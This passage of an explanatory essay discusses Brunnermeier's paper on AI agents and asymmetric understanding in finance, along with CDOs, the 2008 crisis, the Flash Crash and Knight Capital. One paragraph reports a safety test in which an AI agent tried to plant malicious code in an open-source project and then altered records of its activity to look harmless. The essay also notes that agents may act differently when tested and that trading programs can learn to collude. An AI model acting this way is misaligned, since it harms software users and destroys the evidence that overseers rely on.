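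These are worries about the future, and the evidence on coordination is mixed. Brunnermeier cites research by Kartik Anand and colleagues, who found that simple learning algorithms coordinated more than large language models did. The language models behaved in more varied ways but were less predictable.

### Competition can make clarity expensive

A firm that refuses to use systems its staff cannot follow might lose customers to firms that use them. For example, one investment fund might permit only trades that its risk managers can explain, while another permits any trade that made money in tests. The first has to pay the risk managers and pass up some profitable trades. If the second earns one percentage point more each year, investors have a reason to move their money there. The first fund's caution might be worth more in a crisis, but a crisis may not come for ten years.

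Firms already sell agents by appealing to this kind of pressure. A Robinhood vice-president said that investors, expert or not, are "at a disadvantage" without its service. The company's next planned feature would let an agent run a strategy overnight. Customers can't approve each trade while they sleep, so those who want to check every decision would have to give up overnight trading.

Brunnermeier describes two loops that could strengthen this pressure. In the first, people delegate more work to AI, its developers learn from the extra use, and people then delegate still more to the improved AI. In the second, many AI agents make a market so complicated that people need their own agents to take part, which complicates the market further. He also argues that AI firms have too little reason to slow down because they do not bear all the harm if their products weaken public understanding. Nobody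 has yet measured how fast the gap between AI and public understanding is growing, and Brunnermeier lists this as future research.

### From asymmetric information to asymmetric understanding

Brunnermeier presented his paper to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 29 August 2026. In his slides he quoted Harari's forecast, published in The Economist that month, that within a decade nobody will understand finance. The paper describes a way this might happen, which Harari's talks mostly do not.

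Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one party knows something that the other does not. For example, the seller of a used car may know that the engine leaks oil when the buyer does not. But the buyer knows what a leak is and roughly what it would cost to repair, so they can ask for an inspection or a warranty. Better communication and good contracts can reduce the problem because both people think about cars in much the same terms.

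Understanding is asymmetric when the weaker party lacks the concepts needed to understand the stronger one. An AI agent might buy a bond because of a pattern among thousands of variables that matches no human concept. Its owner might not understand even a truthful explanation of the trade, but the agent could predict people fairly well because its training data included a great deal of what they have written about themselves.

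Brunnermeier defines understanding in relation to a question. Someone understands a phenomenon if adding more correct detail to their picture of it would not change the answer. In symbols, let *M* be the person's model and *M′* any correct refinement of it. Let *a*(*M*, *i*) be the answer that *M* gives after an intervention *i*, such as a larger dose of a drug or a change of policy. The person understands the phenomenon if

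‖*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M′*, *i*)‖ ≤ *ε*

for every such refinement and for every intervention that the question covers, where *ε* is the largest difference that would not matter. Understanding is asymmetric if one party understands the other's responses in this sense, while the other's best model of the first party fails the test and systematically misreads it.

His main example is move 37 of the second game in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, and the asymmetry in understanding lasted until they saw the move's value. A machine that trades erratically does not create such an asymmetry, because it understands nothing itself. Two AI traders that are equally unable to understand each other do not create one either.

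Brunnermeier is inconsistent about how deep the problem goes. He writes in his introduction that people cannot interpret the agent's decision rule "even in principle", but his definition requires only that nobody has an adequate translation of it yet. The Go example fits this weaker version, because the commentators did work out the move. Harari's comparison needs the stronger version, because no horse will ever work out what money is.

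### How a society can know more than its members

Brunnermeier's account of experts resembles that of Hardwig, who argued that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Brunnermeier says that a group understands something if each part of it is understood by at least one member, and if institutions let the others judge that member's performance, notice serious errors and impose consequences. He calls this societal understanding, and it corresponds to the shared understanding behind a mortgage.

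People can rely on something in this way without knowing how it works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not explain how it worked until 1971. By Brunnermeier's definition, doctors understood it well enough before then. They knew what it did because they had observed many patients and trusted the institutions that checked the results, and Vane's explanation did not change how they prescribed it.

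This suggests that people could live with opaque AI by judging it by its results, but Brunnermeier argues that drugs are easier to judge this way. Patients take the same compound that researchers tested, and it has a limited range of effects and cannot tamper with the trial. AI developers often change their systems, and an agent can find actions that no tester thought of. It may also behave differently during a test.

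An AI agent can interfere with the evidence that people would use to judge it. Brunnermeier cites an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August 2026. In a cybersecurity test, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then edited records of its earlier activity to make them look harmless. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the result does not indicate how often this happens in normal use.

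AI agents could therefore leave some part of the system with no person who understands it, and the tests that would normally make up for this might stop being reliable. The ombudsman in the mortgage example could still test the bank's model by comparing the bank's decisions with later defaults, but this would work only while the model stayed much the same and did nothing to influence the comparison.

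Brunnermeier also expects prices to become less informative. In Hayek's example, buyers could respond to a higher price of tin without knowing its cause. A central bank often needs to know the cause, because it has to decide whether a fall in bond prices reflects bad economic news or a fault in trading. If it can't tell, it learns less from markets, while the agents can study every speech and set of minutes it has published. They might manoeuvre it into having to lend to their owners, and its officials would realise this only afterwards.

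### Separate markets and blunter rules

Brunnermeier proposes measures that would work even if regulators couldn't interpret the agents. One is to divide financial markets into separate venues, with fast, AI-dominated trading in one and slow, simple orders in another. If the AI venue failed, people could still trade in the slower one, which would also keep human traders in practice. However, each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers in normal times.

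Brunnermeier also wants simpler and stricter rules. For decades regulators have made banking rules more detailed to match the risks banks take. But every distinction in a rule gives banks something to exploit. Suppose a bank must hold capital worth 8 per cent of its risky loans and 2 per cent of its safe ones. If it can make £100 million of risky loans count as safe, it needs £6 million less capital, and an AI could search for ways to do this much more thoroughly than people can. A flat rate of 5 per cent would remove the incentive to pass off risky loans as safe. But it would more than double the capital required for loans that really are safe, and reduce it for risky ones. Brunnermeier accepts that blunt rules treat good and bad risks alike, and calls them a retreat.

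Central banks sometimes leave it unclear whether they would rescue a bank, so that banks do not count on being rescued. Brunnermeier expects AI to find the hidden pattern in such decisions, so he would replace the vagueness with genuine randomness within announced limits. He also suggests that supervisors have more capable AI than the firms they supervise, and that they test what would happen if a widely used model suddenly failed. Requiring people to approve large trades would make someone liable for them, but he notes that a person who cannot understand a trade can only approve it blindly.

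Brunnermeier presents all this as preparation for an extreme scenario, and thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks. He expects AI to detect fraud better, for example, and to give ordinary people financial advice that only the wealthy can afford now. Saphir reported for Reuters that central bankers at the meeting were more concerned with the near-term effects of AI and other financial innovations, although Susan Collins of the Boston Fed welcomed papers that set out stark alternatives.

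The economist Raghuram Rajan gave a more sceptical reply in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*. He asked whether people are easier to explain than AI, and whether the contest would be between humans and AI, since people on both sides would have AI. Regulators already deal with behaviour they cannot explain. They make traders put up capital and collateral, which limits the damage whatever the cause. He also thought AI might keep buying in a panic when people would not.

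Rajan doubted that AI systems would all act alike. He had asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly and got three different verses. This is weak evidence about trading, because there are many ways to rewrite a verse elegantly but fewer ways to respond to a sudden rise in interest rates. His point about humans with AI is stronger. Brunnermeier thinks traders would keep their advantage even if central banks had AI too, but has not shown how large that advantage would be. A central bank would also have to trust its own AI, which again raises the question of who can check it.

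### Could machines make institutions clearer?

AI might also make institutions easier to understand. Brunnermeier himself expects it to check thousands of laws, regulations and rulings for consistency and help simplify them. Suppose a country's tax, employment and planning laws each define a small business differently. A lawyer might need days to find all the definitions, while an AI could list them in minutes and suggest a single replacement. If parliament adopted it, people would find the law easier to follow and would not need AI to read it.

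Machines are also easier to test than people in one respect. A loan officer may not know or admit that an applicant's postcode affected a decision. If the bank uses a model, an inspector can submit the same application with a different postcode and see whether the decision changes. The inspector can repeat this thousands of times, which would tire a loan officer or make them wary, but the method depends on the model being unable to detect the test.

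This is a good reply to the claim that AI must make every institution more opaque, but it works best for written rules. Simplifying lending law would not reveal how a bank's machine-learning model weighs an applicant's history. AI could also lead governments to write longer laws, because legislators would have less reason to keep rules short if machines, rather than people, read and applied them. Brunnermeier warns that rules generated by the authorities' own AI could have so many variables, changing in real time, that the public could not follow them. Much would therefore depend on whether a government asked its AI for the simplest rules that would work or for the most precise ones.

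### Which causes could people change?

Technology does not impose all these causes to the same extent.

| Cause of opacity | How far it is technical | What firms or governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Not at all | Publish the system, or open it to independent inspectors |
| Lack of training | Very little | Pay experts to examine systems on the public's behalf |
| Learned rules | Largely, with current methods | Use written rules for some decisions, even if they predict less well |
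| Speed and volume | Partly | Process trades in batches, or limit how many actions an agent may take |
| Machines dealing with machines | Largely, once many adaptive systems interact | Keep some markets separate, and require different kinds of model |
| Competition | Hardly at all | Make every firm bear the cost of decisions it cannot explain |

Even the largely technical causes take effect only after someone decides to use a learned system for a particular job. A country could let neural networks search for new drugs and still require judges to follow a written rule when deciding who goes to prison. Those decisions might be somewhat less accurate, but the public could argue about the rule.

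Competition makes such choices harder, because a firm that is alone in choosing clarity may lose business to its competitors. A law that applies to every firm can reduce that disadvantage. For example, a government could let rejected borrowers win their appeals automatically when a bank cannot give a reason backed by evidence. The bank would then have to consider the appeals it would lose over unexplained decisions when it compared an opaque model with a simpler one. Brunnermeier suggests a similar rule for collusion, under which firms could be liable for the outcome even if nobody can prove intent.

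## What happened in finance when products and markets became too complex to follow?

Finance is Harari's main example, and its history lets us test his argument. He told The Guardian in 2023 that the crisis of 2007–08 came from securities that few people understood. In 2010 and 2012, automated trading went wrong faster than anyone could follow. People had written the rules for most of the programs involved, so these events differ from the future he describes. But they help show how much harm opacity can do and whether people can work out afterwards what happened.

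### How a collateralised debt obligation works

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds, divided into claims called tranches that take losses in a fixed order. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the idea with two bonds. Each bond has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. Otherwise it pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims. The junior claim pays $1 only if both bonds pay. The senior claim pays $1 unless both bonds default.

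If the bonds default independently, the chance that both default is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and only then does the senior claim fail. The chance that both pay is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the junior claim fails 19 per cent of the time. The total risk is the same as before, since 1 and 19 add up to 20, as do 10 and 10. But the bank now has one very safe claim, which it can sell to a cautious pension fund, and one risky claim.

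The risky claim is harder to sell, so the bank can repeat the process. It takes the junior claims from two separate pools, puts them in a new pool and again sells a senior and a junior claim. The new senior claim fails only if both old junior claims fail, and the chance of that is 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6 per cent. The bank has made something safer than the original bonds from only the riskiest parts of the old pools. Bankers call a CDO made from other CDOs a CDO-squared.

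This arithmetic is correct only if the bonds default independently. If all four always defaulted together, every claim would have a 10 per cent chance of failing, including the two kinds that looked safe.

### How a small mistake became a large one

Repeating the process also magnifies any mistake about how often borrowers default. Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) gives an example with 100 mortgages, each with a 5 per cent chance of default. The tenth claim on the pool pays unless ten or more mortgages default. Suppose a bank combines the tenth claims from 100 such pools into a CDO-squared, whose tenth claim pays unless ten or more of the 100 claims in it fail. The table compares the risks at true default rates of 5 and 6 per cent, assuming that defaults are independent.

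| What the investor owns | Chance of failure if 5% of mortgages default | Chance of failure if 6% default |
|---|---|---|
| One mortgage | 5% | 6% |
| The tenth claim on a pool of mortgages | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| The tenth claim on the CDO-squared | 0.05% | 25% |

An error of one percentage point hardly matters to someone who owns a mortgage, but it raises the risk for the owner of the CDO-squared from about one in 2,000 to one in four.

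Coval and colleagues found the same pattern in a more realistic simulation, in which defaults were partly related. They made a CDO-squared from the middle tranches of 40 CDOs, each containing 100 bonds. When 5 per cent of bonds defaulted over five years, the middle tranche of the CDO-squared earned the top rating, triple-A. At 7.5 per cent it was barely investment grade, and at 10 per cent it lost half its expected value. The senior tranches of the original CDOs lost only 0.01 per cent of their expected value.

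In the real market, the mistakes were larger than this. Many pools contained mortgages from the same areas and the same years, so their borrowers tended to default together when house prices fell. Lending to people with poor credit had grown so recently that there was little history for estimating default rates. And the mortgage securities inside many CDOs were already tranches of earlier pools, so these CDOs were in effect CDO-squareds. The share of CDOs backed by other structured products rose from 2.6 per cent in 1998 to 55 per cent in 2006.

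People can follow all of the mathematics involved. The table fits on a few lines, and an investor who understood it perfectly could still have lost everything by misjudging the default rate. Part of what investors didn't understand was American borrowers and house prices, rather than the securities themselves.

### A billion pages, or four million?

The securities came with extensive documentation. In *Rethinking the financial network* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, estimated that an investor would have to read more than a billion pages to understand a CDO-squared fully. His estimate became a popular illustration of how absurd finance had become.

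The figure is far too high. Haldane's typical CDO-squared had a 300-page prospectus and contained tranches of 125 CDOs. Each CDO also had a 300-page prospectus and contained 150 mortgage securities with 200 pages each. The documents for one CDO therefore come to 300 + 150 × 200 = 30,300 pages, and those for the whole CDO-squared come to 300 + 125 × 30,300, or about 3.8 million. Haldane's formula multiplied the pages of each CDO prospectus by the pages beneath it instead of adding them, as if the investor had to reread all the mortgage documents for every page of the prospectus.

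The difference matters for Harari's argument. At a page every two minutes, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one person would need almost 19,000 years to read Haldane's billion pages but 63 years to read 3.8 million. A team of 63 could read the 3.8 million in a year. Paying for that would make no sense for an investor with $10 million to spend, but many investors could share the cost by relying on somebody else to do the reading.

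Rating agencies existed to assess securities on investors' behalf. A pension fund that bought a triple-A security did not need to read the documents if Moody's had done so competently. This was shared understanding, like that behind an ordinary mortgage. But in 2006, Moody's gave triple-A ratings to 9,029 mortgage securities, more than 30 every working day, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. They were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

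### Hiding bad loans in plain sight

Even an investor who read every page might have missed a carefully hidden problem. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011) proved that, if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, a seller could spread bad loans across many CDOs in a pattern that no feasible computation would find. This holds even if the buyer can see the contents of every CDO and has the right model of defaults.

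The proof relies on some problems being much easier to create than to solve. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but finding those two factors from 39,888,977 takes longer. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy, but no known method on an ordinary computer can find the factors in a reasonable time. Much of the encryption on the internet has relied on this difference.

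A simplified example shows how a seller could use the same idea. Suppose a bank has 100 groups of 20 mortgages. Every loan in ten of the groups will default, and every other loan will be repaid, but only the bank knows which groups are bad. The bank makes 100 CDOs, each containing one loan from each of 20 different groups. A CDO pays out as long as no more than four of its loans default.

There are 200 bad loans, or two for each CDO on average. If the bank assigns the loans at random, only two or three CDOs will typically end up with five or more bad loans and fail. But the bank could make 20 CDOs fail by putting five bad loans into each of them and scattering the remaining 100 over the other 80. A buyer who assumed the bank had mixed the loans at random would have paid far too much for the whole set.

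The buyer can see which groups are in which CDO, but does not know which groups are bad. One way to look for cheating is to check whether any set of ten groups appears together suspiciously often. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten groups from 100, which a fast computer could check. With 1,000 groups, of which 100 are bad, the number of possible sets of 100 has 140 digits, and no computer could ever check them all.

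The proof depends on the conjecture that no efficient shortcut exists, so there might still be one. The groups can be drawn as a row of dots and the CDOs as another row, with a line from each group to every CDO that contains one of its loans. Cheating produces a cluster of dots with slightly more lines between them than chance would produce. Computer scientists call the search for such a cluster the planted dense subgraph problem. Many believe that no efficient method can distinguish a well-hidden cluster from chance, but nobody has proved it. The conjecture is also more specialised than the famous one that P does not equal NP, which concerns a wide class of hard problems.

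Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* points out that the conjecture covers more than the worst cases. This matters because a problem can be very hard in a few unusual cases but easy in most that people meet. The proof relies on typical cases being hard, so it is a better guide to what could happen in a market.

However, the work doesn't show that any bank cheated in this way. In a longer version, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) note that this would be hard to check because there is no public record of each firm's derivative trades. In some versions of their model, buyers could not prove that the seller had cheated, even after losing their money. They also found ways to design tamper-proof products, at least in a simple setting.

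The proof gives Harari less support than it might seem to, because it applies to every buyer with a real computer. An AI would be no better at finding the bad loans than a person with the same computing power. The buyer also knows what a bad loan is and lacks only a list of them. This is asymmetric information, whereas Brunnermeier now fears that AI will create asymmetric understanding.

Sellers did not need such sophisticated methods. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Goldman Sachs let a hedge fund help choose the mortgage securities behind a product called Abacus while the fund was betting that they would fail. One sentence in the prospectus would have been enough to disclose this. Two banks that did not know about the fund's role lost almost $1 billion within months. Goldman Sachs agreed in 2010 to pay $550 million to settle the case, as Fortune's *How CDO games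 blinded economists* (2010) recounts.

### Did people cause the crisis because they did not understand it?

The crisis left 26 million Americans unemployed or underemployed, led to four million foreclosures and destroyed $11 trillion of personal wealth, according to the American Library Association's summary of the US government's inquiry. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which ran the inquiry, concluded in its January 2011 report that the crisis was avoidable and that people had caused it, "not … Mother Nature or computer models gone haywire".

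Much of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's evidence concerns people who understood quite well what they were doing. Executives at the mortgage lender Countrywide recognised that some of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences" and kept making them. Large banks checked samples of the loans they were buying, found that many failed to meet the lenders' own standards, and sold securities backed by them without telling investors. The commission found that many people along the chain from loan to security knew that everything depended on the original mortgages.

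Lenders, bankers and CDO managers carried on because they were making money. They collected fees based on volume and expected to pass the risk to somebody else. The banks that sold the securities also paid for the securities' ratings, and the combined revenue of the three main rating agencies rose from $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, according to figures presented at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing.

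Borrowing made the losses far more dangerous. By one measure, the five largest American investment banks had as much as $40 of assets for every $1 of their own capital. At that ratio, a 2.5 per cent fall in asset values wipes out a bank's capital, even if its managers understand every asset. Much of the borrowing was overnight, so lenders could withdraw it the next day.

Harari argues that regulators failed because the products were too hard to understand. The commission rejected the idea that regulators lacked power, and its main example was the Federal Reserve, which could have set sensible standards for mortgage lending and did not. Setting them required no expertise in CDOs, because a regulator didn't need to know anything about what happened to the loans afterwards to stop banks from lending to people who had no prospect of repaying.

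But some people really did misunderstand the securities, including many of those who made them. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, lists Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS among the firms with the largest losses. These firms had arranged many of the CDOs and kept some of the supposedly safest tranches because they believed their own models. If they had only been cheating their customers, they would have had good reason to sell those tranches too.

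Senior managers often knew very little about these products. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities, but its senior management did not know the terms or risks. The co-head of Citigroup's investment bank told the commission that he had spent a small fraction of 1 per cent of his time on the securities that helped bring the bank close to collapse.

Some of this ignorance would have been easy to cure. Coval and colleagues report that in March 2007 an employee of First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, asked some questions on a conference call and learned that the rating agency Fitch was using a model in which house prices always rose. The assumption was neither secret nor mathematically difficult, but few of the people who relied on the ratings seem to have asked about it.

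Opacity probably did the most harm once the panic began. When the bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, traders believed it was involved in about $5 trillion of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. Haldane said the net payments eventually came to only about $5 billion, but nobody knew that at the time. Banks stopped lending to each other because any of them might have been about to suffer a large loss. A month before the collapse, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what risks Lehman's contracts posed to others.

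Haldane illustrated the problem with a bank that buys insurance from a second bank, which has contracts with many others. To know whether the insurance will pay out, the first bank needs to know whether all the others can pay. In a simulation with a high risk of default and much uncertainty about the links between banks, the range of possible prices for the same insurance was 0.63 percentage points when the second bank had contracts with two others, and 1.36 points when it had contracts with fifty.

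So Harari is partly right about 2008. The crisis would have been smaller if more people had understood the securities, and the panic would have been milder if they had known who owed what to whom. But bad loans, heavy borrowing and pay that rewarded volume would have caused serious trouble anyway. Many people had good financial reasons not to look closely, so their ignorance was as much a result of the incentives as a separate cause of the crisis.

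Four of the commission's ten members dissented from its account, and their views fill 126 pages, according to FDLP's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), a notice to government libraries. Three of them put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, while the fourth mainly blamed American housing policy. The main dispute was over how to rank the causes, and neither dissent treated the securities as impossible to understand.

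### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The mortgage crisis developed over years, but on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered in about half an hour. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. Shares in some large companies briefly traded for a cent, and shares in others for $100,000.

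The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published their explanation on 30 September, almost five months later. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2.32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

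High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. This increased trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, although there were few real buyers. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2.45 p.m. the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

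The selling program followed a rule that fits in one sentence, but nobody would have predicted the result from that rule alone. The same was true of the two booksellers whose programs raise each other's prices. Investigators had to combine records from many firms and exchanges, and they still did not settle what caused the crash. The exchange that ran the futures market disputed the importance of the large sale. In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with misleading other traders by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but experts still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

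### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a mistake in installing software.

According to an SEC order of October 2013, Knight had written new code for eight servers, but a technician installed it on only seven. The new code used a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function the firm had not used since 2003. On the eighth server, the setting switched Power Peg on again. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that tracked when an order had been filled, so Power Peg kept sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

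Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but the firm did not treat such messages as alerts. Once the trading began, staff could not tell what was causing it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old function too. The firm survived only because investors provided $400 million, and a competitor bought it the next year.

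This failure was within human understanding, since people had written every line of the code and could later explain the episode in a few paragraphs. But the firm lost the money in the short time before its staff understood what was happening. Although Harari's argument usually concerns things that people can never understand, understanding something an hour too late can be just as costly in a fast market.

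### Learning to collude without talking

Trading programs that learn their own strategies raise a harder problem, because there may be no faulty line of code to find. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, whose findings Brunnermeier cites, studied such programs in simulated markets.

Suppose two traders know that a share is too cheap. If both buy a little, each makes £4. If both buy a lot, they push up the price and make only £3 each. If one buys a lot while the other buys a little, the first makes £5 and the second £2. Each trader does better by buying a lot, whatever the other does, so competition leaves them with £3 each. They could make £4 each by agreeing to buy only a little, but such an agreement would usually be illegal.

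In the simulations, several learning programs repeatedly traded the same asset. Each recorded how profitable different orders had been in different conditions and increasingly chose the most profitable, though it sometimes tried orders at random. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively and made larger profits than they would have in a competitive market. Prices also reflected less of the information the programs had.

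Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which this happened. When there was little random trading by others, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading. If the price moved in a way that suggested one of them had traded too aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable to be the first to do so. When there was a lot of random trading, an aggressive order sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the program that placed it stopped trying that kind of order. All the programs did this, so they all became too cautious, as if they had agreed to it.

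The researchers could tell the two apart because they had built the market and could rerun it under different conditions. A regulator would see only the orders and prices that actually occurred, and in those both would look much like ordinary caution. The experiments used fairly simple programs in an artificial market, so they do not show that this is happening on real exchanges, but they show that people can explain learned behaviour if they can experiment with the system.

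### What supervisors have said about AI

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading systems might learn that they make more money when markets are under stress, and then act in ways that make such stress more likely. It also thought the systems might collude or manipulate prices without the people in charge of them knowing.

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the world's largest economies, found that many financial authorities were at an early stage of monitoring the use of AI and lacked comparable data. It also warned that many financial firms depended on the same few suppliers of AI models and computing. The International Monetary Fund had recommended in October 2024 that exchanges review the mechanisms that halt trading when prices move sharply, because AI could make such moves faster.

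In a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, 34 per cent of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46 per cent said they understood it only partly. A major reason for this partial understanding was that firms had bought models from other companies. But only 2 per cent of the AI uses in the survey involved fully autonomous decisions. These figures are two years old and firms have adopted more capable systems since, so the 2 per cent figure in particular may now be too low.

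The firms were also rating themselves, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand things, so the true share with a complete understanding was probably below 34 per cent. A firm with only a partial understanding might still be able to ask the supplier, which is how shared understanding normally works. But the supplier can help only if its own engineers know why the model behaves as it does.

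### From explanation to restriction

People eventually produced detailed accounts of all three disasters, even where they disagreed about the causes. They relied on unaltered records and on witnesses they could question. The commission's report appeared more than two years after Lehman failed, and the Flash Crash took months to explain because no regulator had a complete record of orders across the American exchanges. In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to create one, which took more than a decade to finish.

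Investors largely stopped buying structured products before the official explanations of the mortgage crisis came out. Issuance in the United States fell from about $100 billion a quarter at its peak to less than $5 billion a quarter in early 2008, according to Coval and colleagues. Investors could stop buying without understanding each security because they only had to learn that the ratings were unreliable, although by then many of them had already lost a great deal of money.

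Governments later restricted some of the practices behind the crisis. European Union law has banned most new securities made from other securitised products since 2019, which rules out most CDO-squareds. American rules require the sellers of many securitised products to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk, although they exempt many ordinary mortgages. Regulators also moved much of derivatives trading to central clearing houses, a change that Nautilus describes as replacing a tangled network with a hub and spokes. Each bank then has to know only whether the clearing house can pay, instead of tracing a chain of unknown partners. However, a clearing house that failed could bring down many banks at once.

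After the Flash Crash, American exchanges began automatically pausing trading in individual shares whose prices moved too far. These pauses work without anyone knowing why the price is moving, as did the five-second halt that ended the worst of the fall in 2010.

A learned trading strategy may be harder to restrict than a type of security. Anyone who reads the contract for a CDO-squared can see that it contains other CDOs, so a law can ban it. No contract discloses that a program has learned to hold back whenever its competitors do, and its owner may not know either. A regulator would first have to discover the behaviour, probably by testing the program in a simulated market as Dou, Goldstein and Ji did, and then test it again each time it learned something new.

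## Could machines explain their institutions to people, as people cannot to horses?

Investigators needed almost five months to explain the Flash Crash, but nobody could ever explain it to a horse. A horse has no words for a share or a price, and it cannot think about a promise that falls due next year. Slower teaching would not help the horse, or the cow in Harari's later version of the comparison.

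So the comparison with horses depends on whether people lack the ability to understand AI-run finance or only the time. A good explanation might be enough if they only lack time, but no explanation would ever work if they lack the ability. Philosophers were arguing about the limits of human understanding long before anyone worried about AI, and chess, Go and mathematics now provide some evidence.

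### Are there truths that no human could understand?

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds can solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. His favourite example is a rat, which can learn many mazes well but can never be trained to turn right only at prime-numbered junctions. Human minds also evolved, and Chomsky thinks it would be strange if they had no such limits.

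The philosopher Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand the theory. McGinn believed that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that human minds are closed to it, though another type of mind might find the explanation easy.

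The argument from evolution is a good reason to expect some limit to what people can understand, but it doesn't establish where that limit is. Our ancestors had no need to understand quantum mechanics or four-dimensional spaces, but physicists came to understand both with the help of mathematics. Repeated failure is also poor evidence of a limit. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years, but Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and other mathematicians could follow his proof.

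Finance is also much less likely than consciousness to be beyond human understanding. People invented loans, prices and contracts, and AI-run markets would presumably start from these. To show that people are in principle unable to understand such markets, Harari would need a reason to think that AI agents will use concepts people cannot form, and not just complicated combinations of concepts people already have.

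Even people who faced a real mystery could recognize that they didn't understand it. McGinn can state the problem of consciousness and suspect that he will never solve it, whereas a horse doesn't know that there is anything about money to understand. An investor who knows that she can't understand a market can still decide how much to risk in it.

### Can people understand anything that can be explained?

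The physicist David Deutsch thinks machines could explain their institutions to people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers". Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any computation that any other such machine could, given the right program and enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same instructions. An AI therefore can't perform any computation that people can't. It can only work faster and remember more, and people can make up for that by using computers.

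On this view, people differ from horses in kind but from AI only in degree.

Someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but sits in a room answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers satisfy the people outside, yet he has no idea what they mean. Searle wanted to show that computers do not understand language, which many philosophers dispute. But his example is a problem for Deutsch's argument even if he was wrong about that, because a clerk could work through every calculation behind an AI's purchase of a bond and still not know why the AI bought it. The work would also take almost 32,000 years if the decision involved a trillion operations and the clerk did one a second without stopping.

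Deutsch does not claim that following the steps is enough. He thinks people understand the world by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and that only the laws of physics limit what they can explain in this way. The history of science gives this some support, but neither past success nor past failure can prove whether there is any other limit.

### Time, memory and attention

People might be able to understand any one thing an AI does but still never understand most of what it does, because each explanation takes time and there are too many to get through. In that case, the most important thing about an explanation is how long it has to be.

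Psychologists estimate that people can hold only about four items in mind at once, but they can handle more by grouping them. A chess master sees one castled position where a beginner sees a king, a rook and three pawns. Notation and diagrams help in the same way, and a good explanation often depends on finding the right groups.

But some facts may have no short explanation. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer by starting from checkmate and working backwards. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force mate. Strong players can make little sense of most of the moves, although they know all the rules and can see every piece. Many of the moves may have no explanation shorter than the calculation itself.

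A bank's AI system might refuse a loan because of ten thousand weak correlations that do not combine into a few larger patterns. The applicant could understand any one of them, but nobody could take in all of them together.

Teaching people what AI systems have learned should fail if human minds are incapable of understanding it. If people are limited by time and memory instead, they should be able to learn selected ideas with considerable time and effort.

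### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Researchers have tried this kind of explanation in chess. AlphaZero, a program made by Google DeepMind, became far better than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

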